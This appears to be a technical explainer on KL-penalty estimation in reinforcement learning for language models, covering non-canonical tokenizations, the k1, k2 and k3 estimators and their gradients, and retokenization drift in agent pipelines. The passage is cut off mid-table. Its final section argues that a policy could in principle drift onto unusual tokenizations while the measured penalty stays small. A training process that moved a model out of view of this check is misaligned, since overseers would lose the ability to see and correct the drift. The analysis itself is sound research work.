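Chatzi and colleagues measured how often the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B produce non-canonical tokenizations. They built 100 prompts per task and language from Wikipedia texts of 30 to 300 characters, and sampled 100 outputs for each prompt from the models' unmodified probabilities. The table gives the percentage of non-canonical outputs, with Llama first and Qwen second.

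| Output language | Translation | Spell checking | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 5.5 / 8.6 | 0.2 / 0.7 |
| French | 3.5 / 8.6 | 11.8 / 18.4 | 2.2 / 3.7 |
| German | 6.1 / 17.6 | 10.4 / 19.0 | 5.7 / 4.9 |
| Swahili | 18.6 / 37.2 | 17.4 / 19.4 | 10.3 / 18.0 |
| Turkish | 27.6 / 44.4 | 26.8 / 33.4 | 17.0 / 17.0 |

On school mathematics problems in German, where the models reason step by step before answering, the rates were 22% and 29%, so the full range for German is 5% to 29%.

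How often outputs are non-canonical depends heavily on the language and the kind of text. When Llama rephrases English, one output in 500 is non-canonical. When it corrects English text with randomly replaced letters, one in 18 is. Misspelled words are rare strings, and probably cause the same difficulty as "temnospondyls".

Commercial models also produce non-canonical tokenizations, although their providers make this harder to see. Chatzi and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, one from Google and one from Anthropic. Several of the services return only the text and the number of tokens charged, so the researchers looked for identical texts with different token counts. This method misses different tokenizations of the same length. They still found such texts from every model except Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and under 1% of that model's outputs were non-canonical. For GPT-5 mini,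 at least 7% of the Turkish and Swahili prompts produced the same text with different token counts. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

### Why one token is enough

If any part of a token sequence is non-canonical, the whole sequence is non-canonical, whatever tokens follow. Chatzi and colleagues call tokenizers with this property non-recovering, and prove that byte-pair encoding, Unigram and WordPiece have it.

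In byte-pair encoding, every prefix of a canonical token sequence is also canonical. The tokenizer never merges across a boundary that remains in its final output, so it builds the tokens before that boundary without using the text after it, and would produce the same tokens from the earlier text alone. A model that has written "The" as "T" + "he" therefore can't get back to a canonical sequence, whatever it writes next.

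Real tokenizers first cut the text into chunks, roughly at spaces and punctuation, and encode each chunk separately. The theorem carries over to them if every beginning of a chunk would also stay uncut, which is true except for some rules for whitespace and English contractions. Vieira and colleagues give the example of GPT-2's tokenizer, which turns two line breaks at the end of a text into one token but keeps them as two tokens if the letter "I" follows. A model that writes two separate line breaks has therefore produced a non-canonical tokenization, which becomes canonical if the model then writes "I".

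Exceptions aside, the chance of a non-canonical output grows with length. If a model departs from the canonical path with probability $\varepsilon$ at each token, the chance that it has done so within $T$ tokens is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T$:

| Chance of departing at each token | After 50 tokens | After 1,000 tokens | After 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.0003 | 1.5% | 26% | 95% |
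| 0.001 | 5% | 63% | almost 100% |

If a model makes a non-canonical choice with probability 0.0003 per token, about 26% of its 1,000-token responses will contain at least one such choice and so be non-canonical. Geh and colleagues observed that the percentage of sampled texts that were canonical fell as the texts got longer.

The formula also allows a rough extrapolation from the short outputs in the tests above. If these averaged 40 tokens, Llama's rate of 6.1% for German translations corresponds to about 0.0016 per token, and at that rate nearly 80% of 1,000-token responses would be non-canonical. Its rate of 0.2% for rephrasing English would give about 5%. Departures from the canonical tokenization actually cluster on difficult words, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that long reasoning in English could stay mostly canonical while the same reasoning in German would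 not.

### Repeated words

Once a model has tokenized a word non-canonically, it tends to repeat that tokenization. Chatzi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate 100 longer Wikipedia texts into German and tracked each word that the model had tokenized non-canonically. In 88% of cases, the model used the same non-canonical tokenization every time the word came up again. In 10% it went back to the canonical tokenization for all later occurrences, and in 2% it mixed the two.

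Language models predict a word much better once it has appeared in the text. Cao and Rimell tested whether this still holds when the repeated word is split into different tokens. On English news, the average loss was 4.2 for a word's first appearance, 2.6 for a repeat with the same tokens, and 16.7 for a repeat with different tokens. Part of the 16.7 is due to the second tokenization being unusual in itself. But the model seems to copy tokens rather than letters, so after one unusual tokenization of a word, the same tokenization is the easiest to predict when the word is repeated.

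This changes how much of an affected output is non-canonical, but not how many outputs are affected, since a single departure already makes an output non-canonical. In a report that mentions "Stabsoffiziere" (staff officers) ten times, one non-canonical choice at the first mention can change the tokens at all ten.

### What this means for a KL penalty

For a text with a log-likelihood of 200 nats, a gap of half a percent is 1 nat, and the sampling results give a similar figure. A program that scores the model's own texts only on their canonical tokenizations misses $-\log \kappa(s)$ of log-probability on each text $s$. At a canonicality rate of 38%, the average miss is at least $-\ln 0.38$, or about 0.97 nats, because the average of a negative logarithm is never below the negative logarithm of the average.

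When a KL penalty is computed from canonical tokenizations alone, the errors in the two models' log-probabilities partly cancel. Suppose the canonical tokenization accounts for 60% of a text's probability under the reference model and 50% under the policy. Ignoring the other tokenizations underestimates the text's log-probability by 0.51 nats under the reference model and 0.69 nats under the policy, so the log-ratio is wrong by only 0.18 nats. When training begins, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so the errors cancel exactly, however often both models use non-canonical tokenizations.

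These measurements don't show how far the policy's choice of tokenizations moves away from the reference model's during training, which is what matters here, because each describes a single model, usually a finished one. Comparing the two models' canonicality rates would not be enough either, because two models can have the same average rate but differ on the particular texts that the policy has learned to write.

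## What do training systems compute when they report a KL penalty?

Training systems compute an estimate of the token-sequence KL from sampled responses. The estimate is correct on average if the formula is suitable and the policy itself sampled the tokens. Even when the logged estimate is correct, the penalty may not work as intended, because the optimizer uses the penalty's gradient and some widely used training libraries have computed the gradient of a different quantity. Many recent recipes set the coefficient $\beta$ to zero, so the reported number has no effect on training.

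### Estimating the divergence from rollouts

The exact KL is a sum over every response the policy could write. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{113}$ continuations of 24 tokens, the length Ziegler and colleagues used in their story experiment. Training code therefore estimates the KL by averaging over rollouts, which it has to sample anyway.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, gives the usual program. It samples a response from the policy, runs the same tokens through both models, and looks up the log-probability that each model gave to each token. It then adds these up and subtracts one total from the other:

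$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

The average of this sum over all responses from the policy is the token-sequence KL by definition.

Practitioners call the log-ratio at one token k1. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, described two alternatives that are now known as k2 and k3. If $r$ is the reference model's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's, the three estimators are

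$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

The model from the first section answers only "yes" or "no". The reference model gives each answer half the time and the policy gives "yes" 80% of the time, so the true KL is 0.193 nats.

| Estimator | Value for "yes" | Value for "no" | Average over the policy's answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
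| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

k1 and k3 are unbiased, meaning that their averages equal the true KL. k2 is biased, although the bias is small when the two models are close. k3 is k1 plus the extra term $r - 1$, which averages to zero over the policy's samples. The extra term is large when k1 is low, so it cancels some of the noise. It also makes k3 non-negative for every sample.

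k3 is not always less noisy, though. Suppose the policy now says "no" only once in a thousand answers, while the reference model still says it half the time. The true KL is 0.69 nats. k3 gives 0.19 for every "yes" and 493 for the occasional "no". A batch of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing no "no" at all, and then the estimate is less than a third of the true value.

Amini and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and estimated its divergence from the original model, using 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. Averaged over the prompts, the k1 estimate was 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the k3 estimate was 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attributed k3's lower average to numerical instability, since k3 is unbiased in theory. Its larger spread came from negative reviews, which the fine-tuned model rarely wrote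 but which were likely under the original model. They applied k3 to whole responses, whereas training code usually applies it to one token at a time. Ratios for single tokens are less extreme, but they can still be huge when the policy has cut a token's probability almost to zero.

### The tokens must come from the policy

According to PyTorch's documentation, the function *k3_kl_token_estimate* gives an unbiased estimate of the KL only if the scored tokens are sampled from the distribution being scored. For tokens from any other source, the result is still non-negative but does not estimate the KL in either direction.

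Training code routinely breaks this condition. It typically generates a large batch of rollouts and makes several updates with it, so after the first update the tokens come from an old version of the policy. Suppose the policy in the example has reached 80% "yes", but the batch comes from when it was at 50%. Over that batch, k1 averages −0.223 and k3 averages 0.339, while the true KL is 0.193.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open Chinese model, describes a correction that multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old policy. This brings the average in the example back to 0.193. It corrects for sampling each token from the old policy, but not for the preceding text, which the old policy also generated. Amini and colleagues instead multiply by the ratio for the whole response. That is unbiased, but the ratio for a long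 response is a product of thousands of token ratios and can vary enormously.

Sampling settings can cause the same problem. Top-p sampling removes the least likely tokens before each draw, so the rollouts come from a truncated version of the policy. DeepSeek's code records which tokens the sampler removed and also removes them from the policy's distribution during training. Re-encoding can also lead to scoring tokens that the policy never sampled.

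### Sum or mean

Many systems report a mean per token, although the upper bound on the string KL applies to the sum over a whole response.

The mean is common because many developers of reasoning models use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). This algorithm samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the DeepSeek report, its objective divides each response's penalty by the number of tokens in that response.

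This division does not by itself weaken the penalty relative to the reward, because GRPO divides the reward term by the same length. Within a response, $\beta$ is still the penalty per nat of divergence summed over all tokens. If a program instead subtracted $\beta$ times the per-token mean from a reward given once per response, the penalty per nat of that sum would be only $\beta/1000$ in a 1,000-token response.

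### Computing each step exactly

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but k1, k2 and k3 use only the probability of the sampled token. The estimator from Amini and colleagues uses the whole distribution to compute the exact KL at each position in a sampled response, then adds up the positions. In the yes/no example, this gives 0.193 whichever answer the policy samples. For longer responses, the estimate still has some noise because the prefixes $y_{<t}$ are sampled.

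This technique is called Rao–Blackwellization. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than k1's. The estimate also can't be negative, since it sums exact KL divergences. The extra arithmetic is small compared with running the model, which has to produce all these probabilities before it can sample.

On the film reviews, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11. k1 would need about twice as many samples to reach the same precision. Amini and colleagues also trained 18 models with each estimator, with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and looked at the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence. Of these, 76% were trained with the new estimator, rising to 95% among models with a KL below 5 nats. Across five repeated runs, results varied widely with k1 but were steady with the new estimator. All these experiments used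 GPT-2 on short reviews, so the gain for long reasoning is unknown.

### Why the gradient can be wrong when the value is right

A training program can apply the penalty in the reward or in the loss, which is the quantity that the optimizer minimizes directly. Early systems for learning from human preferences, which used proximal policy optimization (PPO), put it in the reward. The program computes the estimate, treats it as a fixed number, and subtracts $\beta$ times that number from the response's score. GRPO made it common to put the penalty in the loss, where the program differentiates the formula for the estimate with respect to the model's parameters.

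*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the second method generally fails. The KL is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the policy affects the KL through both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy writes that response. Automatic differentiation of an estimate captures only the change in log-ratios, because the program treats the sampled tokens as fixed. Putting the estimate in the reward captures only the effect of how often each response is written.

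The yes/no example can be worked through by hand. Let the policy have a single parameter, the log-odds of "yes". At 80% "yes", the gradient of the true KL is 0.222. The optimizer moves against the gradient, so a positive number pulls the policy back towards 50%. The average gradients from k1 and k3 are:

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
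| k3 | −0.078 | 0.300 | 0.222 |

k1 in the reward is correct, but k1 in the loss exerts no pull at all. The derivative of the log-ratio is the derivative of $\log \pi$, which always averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The term only adds noise. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a paper on a model for catalytic materials, nevertheless puts the average log-ratio in the loss and reports that it effectively limits drift. If Tang and Munos are right, something else was limiting the drift, at least whenever the tokens came from the current policy.

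With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model instead of toward it. The estimate is 0.584 for "no" and 0.095 for "yes", so the program penalizes the rarer answer more and the policy produces "no" even less often.

k3 in the loss, the standard GRPO setup, does pull towards the reference model. But its gradient is that of the KL with the reference model first. The two directions react to different changes:

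- If the policy has gone from 50% to 99% "yes", the correct gradient is 0.045 and the one from k3 is 0.49, about eleven times stronger.
- If the policy has gone from 1% to 50% "yes", the correct gradient is 1.15 and the one from k3 is again 0.49, less than half as strong.

So k3 in the loss strongly penalizes the policy for dropping something the reference model often wrote, but only weakly penalizes it for taking up something the reference model hardly ever wrote, which is the change the penalty is mainly supposed to prevent. Reversing the KL also changes the policy that training leads to. Suppose the reference model says "yes" 1% of the time, "yes" earns a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The best policy says "yes" 60% of the time under the intended objective and 80% of the time with the KL reversed.

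k2 has the opposite properties to k1. Its value is biased, but differentiating it in the loss gives the correct gradient, 0.222 in the example. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore proposes an estimator that reports the value of k3 and uses the gradient of k2. DeepSeek's correction has a similar effect, because the code also differentiates the ratio by which it multiplies k3, and this supplies the missing part of the gradient. The DeepSeek report blames the uncorrected k3 for unstable training. When the policy has nearly abandoned a token that the reference model likes, the token gets an enormous weight on the rare occasions when it comes up.

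Whether using k3 in the loss counts as a mistake is partly a matter of taste. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues treat the direction of the KL as a design choice and work out which weights each choice needs when the samples come from an old policy. Tang and Munos call using k3 in the loss a bug, because the pull toward the reference model comes entirely from the term $r - 1$, which is included only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant would leave the KL estimate unbiased but change the strength of the penalty by the same factor.

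### The effect of a token on later tokens

Gradients that are correct for each token can still add up to the wrong gradient for the whole response, because a choice early in the response affects which text comes later, and so how much divergence that text adds. A loss that handles each token separately leaves out this effect.

Recall the policy that opens half of its responses with "Sure", where the reference model does so once in a thousand, and the two models then differ by another 5 nats over the rest of the response. The log-ratio of "Sure" itself is 6.2. A token-wise loss discourages the opening on the basis of these 6.2 nats alone. In the full gradient, as Tang and Munos derive it, each token carries the log-ratios of itself and of everything after it:

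$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\sum_{s=t}^{T} \log\frac{\pi(y_s \mid y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid y_{<s})}\right) \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right].$$

The weight on "Sure" is then 11.2 on average. Putting k1 in the reward produces this gradient because the penalty for the whole response counts against every token in it. A token-wise loss with k3 is further from this gradient. It uses the reversed KL at each position, but on prefixes the policy wrote. Tang and Munos point out that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of any divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses.

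### How much the errors matter in training

These differences may matter little when the policy stays close to the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics with $\beta = 0.001$. Putting k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at the same KL as using a correct token-level gradient, presumably because the two directions of KL are nearly equal when both are small. Putting k1 in the loss did worst, as expected, because its gradient is zero on average.

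The difference was large when the models started far apart. In a second experiment, Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL between them. Training with k3 in the loss reduced the KL only slightly. The correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily, and the full gradient for whole responses reduced it faster.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) is the most systematic comparison. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with five responses per problem of up to 1,024 tokens each. They tried k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss, with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They then tested the models on held-out mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology.

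| Setup | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Qwen performed about the same at the two lowest coefficients as with no penalty, as the theory predicts. Higher coefficients made its training unstable, and Llama's training was unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. When the researchers made four updates per batch instead of one, Qwen's training collapsed at every coefficient.

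Using k1 in the reward gave better models than using k3 in the loss, the other stable setup. The relative improvements in score were 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science subjects for Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, and 16% and 4% for Llama. In a separate test with Qwen at $\beta = 0.1$, adding either k1 or k3 to both the reward and the loss also beat using k3 in the loss alone.

These results are good evidence against k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward. The ranking of the two stable setups is less certain. The comparison holds $\beta$ fixed, but the same $\beta$ produces a penalty of different strength in each setup, and in these experiments a higher $\beta$ consistently lowered scores. Part of the advantage of k1 in the reward could therefore come from a weaker penalty. Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal KL and found almost no difference. The Mila researchers examined divergence and randomness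 during training and concluded that neither directly explained the gap.

They also trained models asynchronously, as large training runs often do to save time. The policy keeps updating while older copies of it are still generating responses. When training was highly asynchronous, it was unstable without a penalty. With $\beta = 0.005$, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilized it, although neither has a correct gradient when the samples come from older copies of the policy.

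### How common is the penalty now?

The penalty is still standard in code libraries, but Lambert says in his lecture that recipes for reasoning models often dropped it and that it is disappearing from recipes for agents, partly because checkable rewards are harder to exploit.

Developers drop the penalty for different reasons. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large open Chinese model, removes it from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". The formula in the report still has a $\beta$, set to 2, but there it limits how far the probabilities from the training software and the sampling software may differ. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics questions, omits the penalty because the policy and a reference model did not both fit in the memory of two H100 processors. For *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert reports that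 a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so he and his colleagues settled on $\beta = 0$.

A paper may include a KL penalty in its stated objective without applying it in training. *DeepTool* (2026) gives the GRPO objective with a k3 term and explains how to compute it, but lists a KL coefficient of 0.0 in its training settings.

Other recipes keep it, usually with a small coefficient:

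- DeepSeek-V3.2 has the corrected k3 in the loss, at a strength that varies by subject. For mathematics, its developers found that a weak penalty or none could work better.
- *iGRPO* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning, has an ordinary k3 term in the loss.
- *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), in which a model trains on the very problem it is trying to solve, uses a coefficient of 0.1 for most applications and 0.01 for algorithm engineering.
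- *ReToolSQL* (2026), on writing database queries, starts at 0.005, drops to 0.001 after 40 steps and to zero after 80. Without any penalty, the entropy of the policy (a measure of how varied its choices are) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stopped improving early.

These papers show that both practices were current in 2026, and that teams that retain the penalty often use it to keep training stable or exploratory. The papers are not a representative sample, and they provide no evidence about closed models.

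Some developers also change what the policy has to stay close to. Lambert says that the recipes for the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no KL penalty and no reference policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes the objective of Kimi K1.5 and K2 as containing a log-ratio to the latest version of the policy, which the training code keeps replacing. The two descriptions are compatible if "reference policy" means a fixed one. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly penalizes divergence from the policy that wrote the current batch, with a coefficient of 0.04. When the coefficient was zero, training collapsed on tasks where the reward came only at the end. Such a penalty restrains each update but doesn't limit how far the policy can move from its starting point over many updates.

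Systems without a penalty may still report the KL. Lambert shows the log of a GRPO run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with $\beta = 0$. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs, while the KL from the starting model rises and then fluctuates. He calls this a healthy shape and says practitioners watch the curve because a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

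## Can a policy drift through re-encoded text while the measured penalty stays small?

In theory, a policy can drift this way if the training program updates it on the tokens it sampled but computes the penalty on re-encoded text. Once the policy has moved its probability onto non-canonical tokenizations, it can change what it writes with little or no measured penalty. There appears to be no documented run in which this happened. Developers have reported training collapses from re-encoding, but these are clearly visible in the training curves, and several recent systems for training agents keep the sampled tokens to avoid them.

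### How re-encoded text gets into training

When a model writes a single response, the sampling program can pass the tokens straight to the trainer. This is harder with agents, which are models that use tools, such as a search engine or a command line, over many turns. A separate program called a harness runs the tools and stores the conversation, and it usually exchanges text with the model, not tokens. Before each turn, a chat template joins the messages into one string, with markers to show who is speaking, and the tokenizer encodes the whole string again.

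Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes the training loop that most people write first. The loop stores the conversation as a list of messages, tokenizes the whole list when the model has finished, and trains on the result. The program keeps running, but the loss occasionally spikes with no obvious cause. This happens because the policy never sampled some of the tokens it is being trained on.

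In October 2025 the team behind Agent Lightning, a Microsoft Research project for training agents, named this problem retokenization drift. Their post, vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, appeared on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. It gives three sources:

- The tokenizer can split the same text differently from the policy, as with "having" in the earlier example.
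- The harness parses a tool call into a data object and later writes it out again, which can change the spacing or even repair a syntax error.
- The sampling program and the trainer can use different chat templates for the same model.

Only the different token split keeps the text the same; rewriting a tool call usually changes it. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind*, a post about the training framework Miles, gives the example of a policy that writes a tool call with no spaces after its commas and colons. The template adds a space after each one, so the next prompt contains text that the policy did not write. Some reasoning models' templates also delete all reasoning before the latest user message. Some harnesses deliver the output of each command as a user message, so with these templates the policy's earlier reasoning disappears in the middle of a task.

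Dong and Qin tested this division on cases they constructed. Re-applying a chat template changed the text in four of six cases, and rewriting a tool call changed it in all nine. The tokens never changed while the text stayed the same. A changed string would distort even an otherwise perfect measurement of the string KL, because the measurement would score text that the policy had not produced. The rest of the analysis concerns lossless re-encoding, where the text stays the same and only the tokens change.

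Even when re-encoding preserves the text exactly, a changed token affects more than the word it belongs to, because the trainer then evaluates the rest of the response using a preceding token sequence that differs from the one the policy had.

### Keeping the sampled tokens

The remedy is to store the token IDs (the numbers that identify tokens in the vocabulary) when the policy samples them, and to train on those. Developers call this approach token-in, token-out, and Hugging Face summarizes it as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the IDs of both prompt and response along with the text. The training program keeps one growing list of tokens for each rollout. It still decodes the policy's output to check for tool calls, but discards the decoded text afterwards. When a tool returns a result, the program tokenizes only that result and appends the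 tokens to the list.

This works only if the chat template keeps the earlier part of the conversation unchanged when a tool result is added. Hugging Face checked 19 model families, and 18 had such a template. The exception, Qwen3, needed a one-line fix.

The approach also saves computing time. A typical software task takes 30 to 50 turns, according to LMSYS. If each turn's tokens exactly extend the previous turn's, the trainer can process the task as one sequence instead of 30 to 50 overlapping ones, in about a tenth of the time.

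Several agent systems from 2026 follow the rule. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) carries token IDs through the whole pipeline. *Polar* (2026) copies the policy's tokens from the sampling program's responses, uses canonical tokens for all other text, and trains only on the policy's own tokens.

Even when the original tokens are stored, the trainer can score a response after a different prompt from the one the policy saw. Some frameworks let the harness re-encode the conversation during the rollout, then swap the original tokens back in for training. *Agent Lightning v1.0* argues that this swap can create the mismatch it is meant to remove. If the policy wrote "h" + "aving" in one turn but read "hav" + "ing" in its next prompt, the trainer should score the next response after "hav" + "ing". The framework therefore joins two turns only when the tokens match exactly, and otherwise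 starts a new training sequence. In its runs with a coding agent, only 36% of rollouts remained a single sequence, although summaries and sub-agents also cause breaks.

Some harnesses deliberately rewrite earlier context, for example by replacing a long conversation with a summary, so the policy never produced the resulting history as a continuous sequence. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last rewrite as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows, which may be a few hundred tokens out of tens of thousands.

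In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks that could take 300 or more tool calls. When the harness returned a re-encoded copy of the policy's output, their program kept the sampled tokens and dropped the copy. In a check of 1,402 samples, every token that carried a gradient was the one the policy had sampled. The average per-token gap between the log-probabilities from the training and sampling software fell from 0.021 to 0.013. But they introduced another change at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from keeping the sampled tokens.

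That second measure concerns the model's architecture. Each layer of T1 has 256 sub-networks called experts and uses eight of them for each token. Small numerical differences can make the training software select different experts from the sampling software, so the trainer replays the recorded selections. The replay does not apply to the reference model, so the measured KL is positive at the first step, when the policy should not yet have moved. Yang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty for this reason. Like the spelling term, this discrepancy would have penalised the policy for a difference that readers could not see in the text.

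Even in models without mixture-of-experts layers, sampling and training software can assign different probabilities to identical tokens. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) isolates these numerical differences and finds that they alone can make training collapse. So if a run goes wrong after a software change, retokenization drift isn't necessarily the cause.

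### How far re-encoding moves a training update

The advice to keep sampled tokens was based on sound reasoning and some unstable runs, but not on a measurement of how a mismatch affects training. Dong and Qin measure this effect. Starting from one checkpoint, they compute a training update on each of three batches: eight rollouts as sampled, the same rollouts with some tokens split in two, and a different batch. Splitting "The" into "T" + "he" changes neither the text nor the reward, so only the tokens differ between the first two batches.

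They then divide the distance between the original and split-token updates by the distance between updates from different batches. The resulting ratio $R$ is 1 when splitting the tokens moves the update as far as replacing the data. A ratio of 1 is a large movement, because two ordinary batches give quite different updates (their cosine similarity averages 0.31).

The main experiments teach a small Qwen2.5 model to add three-digit numbers. Splitting one randomly chosen token per rollout, about one token in 25, gives $R = 0.556$. The effect grows with the number of split tokens, and splitting an early token has more effect than splitting a late one:

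| Tokens split | $R$ for the full update | $R$ for the gradient alone |
|---|---|---|
| One per rollout, latest possible | 0.433 | 0.268 |
| One per rollout, at random | 0.556 | 0.426 |
| One per rollout, earliest possible | 0.715 | 0.614 |
| 3% at random | 0.475 | 0.344 |
| 10% at random | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| About a third at random | 0.945 | 0.972 |

The last column leaves out the optimizer, which can amplify small differences between gradients. The effect of a few split tokens shrinks but does not disappear.

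More of the response follows an early split, but Dong and Qin found that this doesn't fully explain why early splits seem to matter more. The earliest and latest tokens that can be split also tend to be different tokens, so comparing early and late splits doesn't isolate the effect of position.

$R$ rises with the fraction of split tokens in all four models tested, the largest with 8 billion parameters. When about a third of the tokens are split, $R$ ranges from 0.84 for a Llama model to 1.09 for one of the Qwen3 models. These results come from training a small set of added weights. Training every weight of the smallest model lowers the average $R$ from 0.76 to 0.51.

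Displacements from different batches partly share a direction, so they do not fully average out over training. If they did, even a large displacement could be harmless. Dong and Qin measure this alignment on a scale where 0 means no shared direction and 1 means the displacements are identical. The alignment is 0.026 with 3% of tokens split, 0.145 with a third split, and 0.160 with only the earliest possible token of each rollout split. For displacements caused by changing the batch, it is about 0.01. Even at 0.160, the shared part would dominate the sum after about seven batches, because it accumulates while the rest partly cancels. This assumes that the shared direction persists as the model changes, which Dong and Qin did not test.

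### Why a different weighting cannot repair the update

According to vLLM's post, the ratio weights that correct for samples from an old policy cannot correct for retokenization drift. Dong and Qin prove a stronger result for a simple model that stores its probabilities in tables.

In a toy example, a policy produces the strings aa, ab, ba and bb with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. One tokenizer has a token for each whole string, and another has a token for each letter. The policy samples ab, which earns a reward, and the trainer takes one gradient step.

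With whole-string tokens, all four probabilities come from one table. A gradient step raises the logit of ab and lowers the logits of the other strings in proportion to their probabilities. Since ba was twice as likely as bb, its logit falls twice as far. For a step of size 1, the ratio of ba's probability to bb's drops from 2 to about 1.64.

With single-letter tokens, the policy has one table for the first letter, one for what follows "a", and one for what follows "b". The policy sampled "a" and then "b", so the step changes only the first two tables. The ratio of ba to bb depends only on the third, so it stays at exactly 2.

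No choice of weights changes this, because a weight can only rescale a step within a table that the sampled text visits. Unless ba and bb start out equally likely, the two tokenizers can lead to the same new distribution over strings only if both steps are zero. A weighting rule that has to work for every starting distribution cannot rely on that exception. The proof covers per-token and per-response weights, length corrections, and clipping. It doesn't cover real networks, where all contexts share the same parameters. For those, Dong and Qin can only report that none of the five training objectives they tried removed the effect.

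### How much re-encoding happens in practice

The experiments split far more tokens than a real pipeline would change. To estimate a realistic rate, Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 rollouts from each of the four models in three settings (addition, and school mathematics with and without a chat template), then decoded and re-encoded them. Re-encoding changed 4.1% and 5.2% of the smallest model's rollouts in the two mathematics settings, and less than 0.4% for every other combination of model and setting. It never changed more than 0.08% of all sampled tokens, while the experiments split at least 3%.

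When a trainer re-encodes text, the real changes also mostly go in the opposite direction. Of 274 changed places, 201 were merges, in which the tokenizer joined tokens that the policy had written separately. Another 65 moved a boundary, as with "having", and only eight were splits. Merges were too rare in these rollouts for a comparable experiment.

These rates are lower than many that Chatzi and colleagues found for other tasks and languages. The rollouts were in English and at most 200 tokens long, and the sampling program excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which removes many non-canonical choices. Long rollouts in Turkish or Swahili would presumably change more often.

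In the final experiment, Dong and Qin tested whether any of this affects the finished model. They trained 18 pairs of models on school mathematics, using the sampled tokens for one model in each pair and splitting a tenth of those tokens for the other. The model trained on the sampled tokens scored higher in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the average effect could be zero.

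The analysis they preregistered leaves out two pairs in which the model trained on sampled tokens had very low accuracy, and gives a lead of 2.9 points with an interval that excludes zero. They rightly put less weight on it, since dropping pairs in which one model did badly favours that model. Chance also affects these runs a lot. Changing only the order of the data made the gap between two otherwise identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

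This experiment could not have revealed a policy drifting into unusual spellings. Both models trained on a fixed set of rollouts from the starting checkpoint, so neither trained on its own changed output, and none of the five objectives had a KL term. The results describe how re-encoding affects the part of the update that comes from the reward, but not how it affects the penalty.

### Four combinations of gradient and penalty

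A training program separately sets which tokens receive credit for the reward and which tokens the penalty scores. The following argument rests on the definitions and a small example, not on results from any training run.

The example reuses the strings A and B from earlier, where the policy has gone from writing B 1% of the time to half the time, almost always with the non-canonical spelling. Suppose that B earns a reward of 1 and A earns nothing, that $\beta$ is 0.2, and that the program subtracts the penalty from the reward. The best policy under the intended objective writes B 60% of the time. The net rewards for the drifted policy are:

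| The policy samples | Penalty on sampled tokens | Penalty on re-encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| B, canonical | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, non-canonical | −0.70 | 1.00 |

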